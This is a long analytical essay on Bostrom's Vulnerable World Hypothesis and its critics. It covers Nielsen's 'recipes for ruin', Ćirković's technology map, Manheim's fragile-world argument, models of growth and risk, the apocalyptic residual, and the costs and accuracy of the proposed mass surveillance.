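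When Bostrom says that humanity has been lucky, he may mean only that careful policy does not explain why it has not drawn a black ball, and the history of the bomb supports him on that. But luck normally implies that things could easily have gone worse. If the urn held no black ball, humanity was never in danger of drawing one, and Bostrom does not claim to know whether it holds one. Calling humanity lucky in this stronger sense therefore assumes part of what the hypothesis is supposed to leave open.

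Bostrom's nuclear evidence concerns luck in handling a technology after its invention. He cites Carl Lundgren's estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, and notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. Both views concern the risk after the ball had been drawn. A narrow escape would mean that the superpowers handled a grey ball badly, but it would be little evidence about the colours of the balls still in the urn.

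### Directed search and recipes for ruin

People often argue that certain dangers cannot exist because we have survived this long. Ice-9, a fictional form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel, freezes any ordinary water it touches. If it were easy to form, the argument goes, it would have formed by chance long ago and we would not be here. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable as far as chance is concerned. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing have produced only a minute fraction of them. Somebody who understands water well could go straight to the arrangements most likely to cause trouble.

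A serious objection to estimating the odds of a black ball from past draws is that people rarely discover dangerous weapons by accident. They usually find them because they have learned enough to know where to look. Past inventions, made with less knowledge, are therefore a poor sample of what a more knowledgeable civilization will invent.

Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. He once assumed that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology determined whether such recipes existed, but he now thinks they also depend on contingent facts. For example, whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems can already recognize, so the same pathogen might be harmless in one population and disastrous in another.

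Nielsen's most elaborate example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains instead of silica. A thin coating of magnesium oxide keeps each grain stable. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to suspect that one is possible. Eventually their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium burns hot enough to ignite through the coating and to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry works, the planet is a vulnerable world that seems safe until somebody understands combustion, after which anyone can start the fire.

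Nielsen's planet needs only a different surface, while "easy nukes" requires different physics. His example is therefore a better answer to anyone who thinks a black ball would have to break the known laws of nature, but it isn't evidence that Earth has a similar weakness. His figures for real bombs narrow the gap between that planet and Earth a little. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000, and he estimates that a B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. A first bomb is expensive because of its fissile material, not the energy it releases.

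### Ćirković's technology map

If understanding can direct a search towards dangerous inventions, it might also direct people away from them. This is roughly what the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes in a comment written for *Global Policy*. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats technological change as essentially random and then tries to control the results. He would rather "look into the urn, identify black balls, and locate them", and presumably leave them there. (The comment's other proposal, about totalitarianism and the apocalyptic residual, does not depend on the map.)

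Ćirković criticizes Bostrom's statement that giving up technology in general looks "exceedingly unpromising". He compares it to the problem of repairing a broken-down car, which has tens of thousands of parts. Repairing a car in general looks just as unpromising to an owner who knows nothing about those parts. But the owner takes it to a mechanic rather than buying a new car or demanding that the manufacturer monitor every part. The mechanic cannot describe each component but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

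Ćirković wants a similar map of technology, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before reaching others. Analysts would assess the risk of each branch, and governments could then decide what to suppress. He thinks technology is especially suitable for mapping because even a surprising invention goes through development, testing and improvement, and engineers can explain each step in terms of neighboring technologies. Forecasters already use patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations. He describes a mathematical method, already used in the aerospace industry, for choosing among such techniques for a given technology when the criteria conflict and the data are vague.

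The comment is partly unfair to Bostrom. Ćirković writes that the phrase "technology policy" occurs only once in the paper, but it also opens the journal version's list of policy implications. Bostrom rejects only a general halt, and he too recommends restraint in particular areas. The textures and elastic bands in his urn already amount to a rough map. Ćirković acknowledges a "mild deviation" from the urn at that point, and he allows that mapping could come under Bostrom's heading of more risk assessment. They disagree mainly about how much anyone can foresee about technologies that haven't been invented yet.

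The mechanic is a weak analogy for foreseeing distant technologies. Mechanics know which parts fail because thousands of similar cars have failed before, and because somebody designed the car. Nobody has that experience of technologies that do not yet exist. Ćirković answers the objection that the task is too complex by citing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Auguste Comte on the chemistry of stars and Orville Wright on flying from New York to Paris. He therefore thinks the burden of proof lies with the sceptic. But these errors also count against the map, since people like Comte and Wright would have drawn it. Nielsen adds the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and who predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

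Another problem is that a map of possible inventions may not be detailed enough to show which ones are dangerous. A map made in 1930 might have included "energy from the atom", since H. G. Wells had already imagined nuclear war in a 1914 novel. But the danger to civilization depended on whether a bomb would need kilograms of rare material or a sheet of glass, and establishing that took years of nuclear physics. Identifying a technology as a black ball with any confidence may therefore require most of the research needed to invent it.

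A complete map would also be dangerous to have. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them by producing information hazards, meaning true information that helps somebody do harm. The Wells novel that Ćirković discusses in a footnote is an example, because it helped inspire Szilard's thinking about the chain reaction. Nielsen describes a later case, in which the bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear weapon but declined to explain it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Controls on plutonium were still an obstacle to building one, but a recipe for ruin would by definition have no such obstacle.

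Keeping the map secret would help only up to a point, because governments acting on it would have to forbid research without giving reasons, the position Szilard is in at the start of Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. A coarse map would avoid much of this problem. For example, it could include the already public fact that cheaper uranium enrichment makes nuclear weapons easier to build, and funders could act on that without learning anything a terrorist could use. Such a map is feasible and worth having, but it would not reveal a black ball in a branch of science that nobody yet thinks is dangerous, the case for which Bostrom wants general protection.

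### Does a technology have a colour of its own?

Many scholars of technology would object to the urn's premise, because they deny that an artefact's effects are fixed in the artefact. Brey (2005) illustrates this view with the contraceptive pill. On a realist account, the pill has inherent powers and helped to cause sexual liberation, whereas constructivists hold that people already in the middle of a sexual revolution took up the pill and gave it a role, and that it had no liberating power by itself.

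Views of this kind are common in the field. Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, credits constructivism with freeing the study of technology from determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* describes social shaping or social construction as the dominant paradigm among academic specialists. These are general positions, and Brey's predates the urn by more than a decade, but they conflict with the idea that a ball is black before anyone draws it.

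Bostrom's own examples give the constructivists some support. He says that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although the Europeans who invented them prospered. Similarly, Nielsen points out that fire is much less dangerous in a town with fire engines, building laws and materials that resist burning. He concludes that the hypothesis is about whole sets of technologies and the institutions around them. On that view, drawing a vaccine from the urn can lighten the colour of a pathogen that has not yet been drawn.

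This criticism applies less to the exact hypothesis than to the urn image, because the hypothesis already makes the danger depend on policing, governance and motives. Constructivists could even say that Bostrom has conceded their point, but they would find the physical part of his examples harder to account for. People can decide what a bomb means and who may own one, but their interpretation doesn't change how many people die within a given distance of the explosion. A ball's colour therefore depends on both its physical effects and the society that draws it, but the urn image leaves out the society.

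### The urn in models of economic growth

Economists have used the urn more formally, mainly to ask whether drawing faster is more dangerous. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that speed should make no difference in Bostrom's analogy, since the same balls come out, only sooner. This is consistent with the formula for the probability of drawing no black ball, (1−q)^n, where q is the chance that any one draw is black and n is the number of draws, because the formula does not include the time the draws take.

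Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite Bostrom's paper and treat the urn as an example of "transition risk", the risk from developing new technologies. They contrast it with "state risk", the risk from living with existing technologies. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, because each year brings another chance of war even if nobody invents anything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study existential catastrophe, a more severe outcome than Bostrom's threshold.

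In their model of transition risk, the danger per year is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ. If progress doubles in speed, society passes through the same range of technologies in half the time. If ζ is 1, the yearly danger doubles but lasts half as long, so the total danger is unchanged. This case matches the basic urn and an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones, who compares invention to Russian roulette. If ζ is 2, the yearly danger quadruples and the total doubles, as might happen if hurried laboratories made more mistakes. If ζ is one half, the total falls by about 30 per cent.

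Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will usually give up more consumption for safety. Clancy (2023) explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that if a wealthy society would spend much more on protection, it may be safer to become wealthy soon, because every year before then carries some risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response widens the range of conditions in which faster growth lowers transition risk. Part of the reason is that some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether one risky project is under way or ten, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

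These results depend on the assumption that governments weigh consumption against safety correctly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a bad enough policy failure could reverse the results, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. The results also depend on the assumption that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the overall pace.

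The urn model leaves out state risk, the danger from technologies a civilization already has. In Bostrom's image, a civilization that stopped drawing would be safe, apart from the misery of permanent stagnation. But if its existing technologies carried a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe per year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a less than 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high. They qualify this in a passage that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). If risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth does increase transition risk, the danger from developing new technologies. The safest growth rate may then be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

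## How have scholars tested and revised the hypothesis?

Bostrom's hypothesis applies only while technological development continues and civilization has not "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition. Refuting it would require showing that development could continue indefinitely under that condition without ever making devastation extremely likely. No historical record can show this, because Bostrom claims only that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", which could be after another 500 safe years.

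### Evidence for and against

A catastrophe would not settle the matter either. Nielsen points out that someone could in principle refute the belief that the world is friendly by inventing a cheap technology that immediately wiped out humanity. Even that would not show the disaster had been nearly inevitable, since improbable disasters sometimes happen. The best test would compare many civilizations, but humans know of only one. Nielsen also doubts that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" would have a clear meaning for beings very different from humans.

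Adopting Bostrom's remedies would make the hypothesis harder to test. If states built near-perfect policing and strong global governance, and civilization then survived for a thousand years, the new institutions might have prevented a catastrophe, or there might never have been any danger. Survival alone would not show which explanation was right. Only direct evidence would help, such as a physicist's proof that an easily built bomb was possible.

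The word "sufficiently" causes another difficulty. If it means "enough to prevent devastation", then any civilization that survives a dangerous invention has by definition sufficiently left the default condition, and no survivor could be a counterexample. Bostrom says that policing must make certain crimes virtually impossible, but he does not say how far short of this standard a civilization could fall and still count as having left that condition.

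Bostrom also does not say how soon devastation has to follow. Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war approaches certainty over enough centuries, so with no time limit, existing arsenals might already satisfy the hypothesis. Since he counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball, he must have a shorter period in mind, perhaps years or decades.

Ćirković finds an ambiguity in the condition that technological development "continues". He argues that development is semi-anarchic, because nobody directs it, and that all three features of the default condition become relevant only once a dangerous invention exists. If people steered research away from danger, development would continue but the predicted capabilities might never arrive. The criticism of the wording is fair, but keeping every laboratory away from a profitable line of research would take strong global governance, and a civilization capable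 of that would already have left the default condition in one respect.

When the working paper appeared, many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have killed 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend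 in the damage done by small actors.

These data are much stronger evidence against a gradual slide into a Type-1 vulnerability than against a sudden one. In the "easy nukes" story, nobody could have predicted what Szilard was about to discover from a chart of small-group violence drawn up in August 1933. The data also have no bearing on first strikes, pollution or laboratory accidents, because those dangers don't come from small groups with unusual motives.

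Nielsen thinks people can judge how plausible the hypothesis is even if they can't test it in the usual way. He cites fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, which people probably did not suspect until they encountered them or came to understand the science. He adds that these judgements depend heavily on training, since physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce surprising effects and economists mostly have not. He finds it unsatisfactory that experts disagree partly because of what they happened to study.

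Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, partly because that would require ruling out all four of his types of vulnerability for all future technology. If each type had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning up, the chance of at least one would be 34 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be about 8 per cent, which would allow some confidence that the hypothesis is false. Nobody has evidence to justify figures that low, so Bostrom's claim is defensible. It is also modest, because the same ignorance is a reason not to be confident that the hypothesis is true. Much of the hypothesis's plausibility comes from its breadth. A narrower prediction, such as that within 50 years one person will be able to kill a billion others, would be easier to doubt and more useful to a government.

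### The Friendly World Hypothesis

In the opposing view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays in the default condition. He implicitly believed this for most of his life. In practice, it meant pursuing science aggressively and banning particular harmful products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, but never the basic research behind them.

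Nielsen could have stated his hypothesis as the negation of Bostrom's, so that exactly one of the two had to be true. He considers that a minor benefit and says that several things go wrong with this approach. He does not list them, but one is that the negation would be true of a world in which the worst future technology had a 40 per cent chance of destroying civilization, since 40 per cent is not "extremely likely", and few people would call that world friendly. Nielsen prefers to state a position that is interesting in its own right and to treat the worlds between it and Bostrom's as a continuum.

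Taken literally, both hypotheses could be true. Nielsen writes of civilization being "extinguished", whereas Bostrom's threshold falls well short of extinction. If a technology were certain to kill a fifth of humanity but could do no worse, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition but still friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen calls his version rough, and if both hypotheses used the same threshold, they could not both be true.

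Naming the friendly view is useful because many people hold it without defending it. Nielsen had expected people to have an instinctive yes or no view on whether cheap, easy recipes for catastrophe are possible. He also met others who preferred not to discuss the question, and so kept the usual, friendly view without having to argue for it. He thinks that view made sense when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but that the past century of science should make people reconsider it. This is a reason to ask people who hold the view to argue for it, though it does not show that they are wrong.

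### The Fragile World Hypothesis

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that civilization could collapse without drawing a black ball. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape in search of rewards. A black ball is a trap that destroys the robot. Manheim adds the danger that the robot's digging weakens the ground until one more step sets off a landslide.

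His main example is farming. A family farm once needed people, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. If something failed, the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour, because trouble on one farm did not usually spread to the next. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers go down, a grain farmer may be unable to run the irrigation, and a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock.

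Manheim gives a formula for the probability that a system fails when it needs every one of its N components. If component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, that probability is 1 − (1−F₁)(1−F₂)…(1−F_N). If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system's risk for that year is about 3 per cent with three components and 63 per cent with 100.

Backups reduce this risk if they fail independently. If each of the 100 components has an independent backup that also fails 1 per cent of the time, the risk to the whole system drops to about 1 per cent, but it stays at 63 per cent if every backup has the same fault as the component it replaces. Manheim therefore worries about hidden dependence. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single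 factory, which had shut down. He also cites the Spectre flaws, which affected every computer processor that used a particular method of predicting its next instructions.

Companies have too little incentive to fix such problems, because the most a company can lose is its own existence, even if its failure would bring down others. They therefore spend less than would be best for society on resilience, which is a public good in economic terms. Manheim compares this neglect to pollution in Bostrom's climate example.

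### What a fragile world requires

Manheim lists assumptions that must hold for the hypothesis to be true. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep becoming more efficient and less resilient. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap. Weaknesses must also stay hard to find, because otherwise engineers could fix each one before it did much harm.

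Fragility leads to collapse only if people also cannot return to simpler methods. This is plausible in many industries, where companies have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have retired. Failures must be rare enough for the system to become too complex for anyone to repair or replace. They must also spread from one system to another, or hit many systems at once.

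Manheim's argument requires failures to be rare, because frequent small breakdowns draw attention to weaknesses and attract money to fix them. If companies invest just enough to prevent most breakdowns, complexity can build up unnoticed until a failure is very large. Manheim (2018) calls this the "complexity overhang" in an earlier draft of *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*. It makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because a long period without serious failures could mean either that systems are robust or that the overhang is growing. Other parts can be checked more directly. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back. Repeating such studies could show whether dependence is increasing, but not that it will keep increasing without limit, which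 is the strongest and least supported part of Manheim's claim.

In the draft, Manheim also concedes that a complexity overhang alone would not create an existential risk. Even if food supplies almost completely collapsed, some self-sufficient group would probably survive with enough genetic diversity to continue. But Manheim fears that a gradual collapse would leave other people hungry and desperate enough to attack such groups. Bostrom's hypothesis does not require this further step, because a famine that killed 15 per cent of humanity would already meet his threshold for devastation.

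### A fifth kind of vulnerable world

Manheim presents fragility as a fifth possibility beside Bostrom's four types. He relies on the exact version of the hypothesis, which refers to "a set of capabilities" instead of a single destructive invention. He argues that even if someone proved the urn contained no black ball, the world might still be vulnerable because of the white and grey balls already drawn. The urn image does miss this possibility, but fragility is less clearly a new type, because its incentives resemble those in Type 2b, where many people each contribute a little to a common disaster. The main difference is that emissions, a Type 2b case, do damage as they accumulate, whereas a fragile supply chain may work perfectly until a shock arrives.

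Manheim differs from Bostrom more on remedies than on diagnosis. He agrees that restricting technology and strengthening global governance could help. But he argues that catching terrorists or making people's motives more alike would not, because ordinary managers create the danger by cutting costs. He wants funders to invest in technologies that promote resilience, and to ask how the products of other research might fail and what else would fail with them. Even a powerful world government would need this knowledge, because it could not regulate a dependence that nobody had noticed.

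In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) take up Manheim's mechanism without his claim that it is inevitable. They cite him on infrastructure that may be impossible to replace and on increases in complexity that people cannot reverse. They describe catastrophe as the product of a hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, and a vulnerability, which determines how bad the result will be. Amplification makes the damage much larger than the direct impact. They add "latent risk", which present conditions create but which becomes active only in a later state, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe.

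Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute growing vulnerability to closer global connections, declining diversity and reliance on complex technology. They borrow an illustration of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. This improves on a simple account of rising fragility because it shows how the same connections can protect against small shocks and make large ones worse. Fewer local shortages would therefore be poor evidence of safety from a global one.

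"Vulnerability" has another meaning in moral philosophy. Liedo and Rueda (2021), in *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*, distinguish the fragility all humans share from the greater exposure some people face because of their social circumstances. They argue that even technologically enhanced descendants of humans would remain vulnerable, and that some vulnerability is worth keeping because it leads people to care for one another. They mention Bostrom's hypothesis only in a footnote, where they note that planetary existence might also be vulnerable but do not pursue the matter. Ćirković nevertheless lists their article among critical discussions of Bostrom's policy suggestions, and citations like this can make a debate look larger than it is.

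### How many people would use a black ball?

Hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe, which seems a good reason to doubt the importance of the apocalyptic residual, the few people who want one. Only those among them with the necessary knowledge and materials are dangerous. A cult that wants the world to end cannot be bargained with, as a terrorist group with political aims might be, but it is likely to be smaller and perhaps less competent.

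The objection is weakest for "easy nukes", where hundreds of attackers could together cause a global catastrophe without any of them wanting one. Bostrom compares them to malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom, while others have acted from ideology or curiosity. He grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, but the comparison shows that people attack strangers for many reasons other than wanting the world to end.

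The objection is stronger where one attack must do all the damage, or where few people have the means. Bostrom offers no survey or count to support his figure of more than one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide. At that rate, if only 100,000 specialists could make the weapon, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that any of them belonged to the residual. If the true rate were one in 100 million, there would be 80 potential attackers worldwide. That would be too few to destroy hundreds of cities with one bomb each, but more than enough to release a pathogen that needed only one attacker.

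### The Ye Wenjie effect

Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays little attention to how people come to belong to the residual. He argues that its membership changes, as that of the richest 1 per cent does. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when a message arrives from another planet, she invites its inhabitants to invade.

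Ćirković describes two ways in which totalitarian governments and ideologies could produce such people. Some embrace the movement's nihilism, and others become so disappointed with the world that they lose all empathy. He recommends limiting totalitarianism and deradicalizing those it has affected. He also fears a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to stop the residual creates more of it.

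Ćirković's evidence is the novel and a body of scholarship on totalitarian psychology. These make the mechanism believable, but he does not estimate how much of the residual it explains. The novel also contains a rival explanation, since Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire radicalized by deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature independently of its use to humans. Ćirković could perhaps count any apocalyptic creed as a totalitarian ideology, but then his proposal would be close to the circular claim that extremism produces extremists.

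### What a smaller residual would achieve

Even if Ćirković is right about the cause, his remedy has to overcome Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The two figures correspond to different degrees of uncertainty about how many attackers devastation would take. Halving the residual moves it down by log₁₀ 2, or 0.30 of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). That is 5 per cent of the range if the possible numbers cover six orders of magnitude, and 10 per cent if they cover three. Larger cuts help more, but slowly:

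| Cut in the residual | Fall in Type-1 risk, six-order range | Fall in Type-1 risk, three-order range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 17 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |

If totalitarianism accounted for half the residual, abolishing it completely would therefore achieve only the result in the first row. Totalitarianism would have to account for nine tenths of the residual for its abolition to achieve the result in the second.

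The result depends on the assumed range. Bostrom's illustration is a technology that might let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. With eight billion people alive, his threshold of 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take 1,200 attackers if each killed one million people, two if each killed a billion, and one if that person killed everyone. If the residual numbered 8,000 and each member succeeded once, halving it would not prevent devastation in any of the five cases. Even in the mildest case, it would have to shrink by more than 85 per cent to keep deaths below the threshold.

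Ćirković does not expect to eliminate the residual, but argues that reducing it would still buy time. The estimate of 5 or 10 per cent leaves out this benefit. Suppose a single attacker could release a devastating pathogen, one succeeds every ten years on average, and scientists need ten years to develop a defence. Civilization would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. With half as many attackers, the chance would rise to 61 per cent. But if an attacker succeeded every week on average, halving their number would delay the catastrophe by only about a week. His proposal is most useful when successful attacks are already rare and a defence is being developed.

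He also suggests that even Type-1 attacks probably require a minimum number of people to coordinate. This would make deradicalization more effective, since removing a few members could disable a whole group. Bostrom, however, designed his "easy nukes" scenario so that each attacker can act alone.

Limiting totalitarianism may help more with Type-2a vulnerabilities, where Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives because only a few governments matter. Ćirković concedes that totalitarianism might be an advantage against Type-2b vulnerabilities, since intrusive surveillance would probably detect the slow build-up of many small harmful acts.

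## Does the case for surveillance and global governance follow?

Moving from the hypothesis to a policy takes several steps, and Bostrom defends only some of them. The full argument would run as follows.

1. Technology may at some point give individuals, small groups or states the means to devastate civilization, and under present institutions devastation would then be extremely likely.
2. Against some of these technologies, milder safeguards such as secrecy, deterrence and controls on materials would fail.
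3. Civilization could then survive only if authorities intercepted almost every attempt, which means watching almost everybody, and if some power could bind states that refused to cooperate.
4. The danger may appear sooner than governments could build such institutions.
5. There is therefore a reason to start building them in advance.
6. That reason outweighs the costs and dangers of the institutions.
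7. Governments should therefore build them.

Bostrom treats step 1 as an open question, argues for steps 2 to 4 and concludes step 5. He does not assert that the reason outweighs the dangers, so he does not reach step 7. But many of his critics argue as if he had, and much of what they write is about the dangers he set aside.

### Did Bostrom recommend the panopticon?

Futurism reported in 2019 that Bostrom argues mass government surveillance "will be necessary". The Next Web (2019) joked that all we need to do is stop Google, agree on morality, create a surveillance state and establish a one-world government. The joke combines his four possible responses into a single plan, although he thinks the first two have limited promise. The article also said that Bostrom "isn't endorsing the view as correct". He told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

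In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an early reader had predicted that journalists would report an extreme hypothetical as a recommendation. The reader quoted "preemptive assassination" from the draft, where the published version has "preemptive incarceration".

Both sides can quote the paper. Under the heading "Policy Implications", Bostrom writes that civilization "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance for general protection against easily used means of mass destruction, but in the discussion he offers "no judgment" on the overall balance. The two statements are compatible, because he can say what general protection would require without recommending it. But he could have expected some readers to take a requirement listed under "Policy Implications" as a recommendation, so he bears some responsibility for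 the confusion.

Bostrom's defenders on the forum are right that he does not think a small credence in the hypothesis is enough to require watching everyone on earth, since he argues that a small credence gives only a small reason to do so. But some of them wrongly confine his claim to a single example, a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious release. He does write of that example that it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack the machinery of control. However, the claim in the policy summary covers a whole class of inventions, and he concludes that general stabilization would require closing the gaps in both policing and global governance.

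The two sides also disagree about whether surveillance would be necessary even if such a pathogen existed. Critics say that cheap vaccines, better masks or genetic improvements to the immune system would work as well. Defenders answer that if these were enough, the pathogen would not devastate civilization by default and so would not be a black ball. This is a fair reading of the term, but it makes the need for surveillance partly a matter of definition. It is still unclear how often a defence will come too late.

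There is reason to think the case for surveillance and global governance sometimes follows, because defence can be harder than attack. A vaccine has to be discovered, made and delivered to billions of people, whereas an attack has to succeed only once. At $20 a dose, vaccinating eight billion people against one pathogen would cost $160 billion, and the attacker might then design another. A defence that works against many pathogens at once, such as clean indoor air, would not have to be repeated for each one and would not require surveillance.

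### What the panopticon would do and cost

The wearable device in Bostrom's scenario sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers. Software there classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and refers anything suspicious to an officer. The wearer may remove the device only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and people watch the officers for abuse. People cannot use encryption to hide from the system, because the cameras see what they type and what appears on their screens.

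Bostrom's estimate that this would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP depends on how GDP is measured. At $140 a head, the cost in 2019 would have been about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), but about 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost would have to fall to about $114 a head to stay below 1 per cent at market exchange rates.

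Neither measure is clearly right, because countries buy cameras and computer chips at world prices, which favours market exchange rates, but would pay the officers local wages, which favours purchasing-power parity. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much video the officers would have to watch. If the software sent them one minute of video per person per day, and each officer watched for eight hours, about 16 million officers would have to be on duty every day. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost about $21 per person monitored. If the software sent ten minutes, wages alone would cost about $208 per person, well over the whole budget. The price therefore depends on how often the software raises false alarms.

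In a note, Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of this work. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. This would put a check on the officers, but if each person triggered one alarm a year, everybody would have to review an average of 100 clips a year.

### How accurate would it have to be?

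False alarms matter for justice as well as cost. Bostrom mentions that governments without universal monitoring might lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks the public in the "easy nukes" scenario would probably accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter once a few great cities were in ruins. A milder policy would only bar suspects from buying the necessary equipment, and another would make only listed suspects wear the tag.

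Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotters, and that an indicator identifies all of them. If it also wrongly identifies one innocent person in 10,000, it will flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter, which is the ratio Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept. An error rate of one in 100 would be impressive for most predictions about human behaviour, but governments would then have to imprison about 80 million innocent people. Continuous monitoring might work better than prediction, because governments could wait until somebody began to assemble a weapon, provided that the preparations looked different from ordinary activity.

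The system would also have to miss very few plotters. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 attempts would succeed. If each success destroyed one city, the result would be terrible but perhaps not the devastation of civilization as Bostrom defines it, whereas if a single success released a pathogen that killed billions, the system would have failed completely. Even if the police stopped 99.9 per cent, about eight attempts would succeed, and the chance of stopping all of them would be about one in 3,000. For that chance to exceed 90 per cent, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 100,000.

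These figures assume that every member of the apocalyptic residual attempts an attack, and the certainty of being caught would discourage some of them. But the residual is by definition made up of people whom punishment does not deter. Surveillance therefore protects less reliably against the single catastrophic release that Bostrom uses to justify requiring every state to take part than against attacks that each do limited damage.

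### When the state is the danger

Liberal critics object that states have themselves caused many of the worst disasters in history, often within their own borders, through massacre and famine. A government with the powers Bostrom describes would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a motive to crush dissent and to suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including some that would protect people. It might also seek out dangerous weapons to keep its lead. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons as a safeguard against any state that tried to rebuild its own.

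He also describes, in a note, a future in which rulers devastate civilization by killing their own populations. At present, mass killing usually harms a ruler because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. An AI police force that could put down any resistance and robots that could replace human workers would remove both deterrents. He adds that such a ruler would have less reason to kill, since the police would keep him in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a high standard of living. This is reassuring only if rulers kill for power or wealth, and some have killed for ideology or out of hatred.

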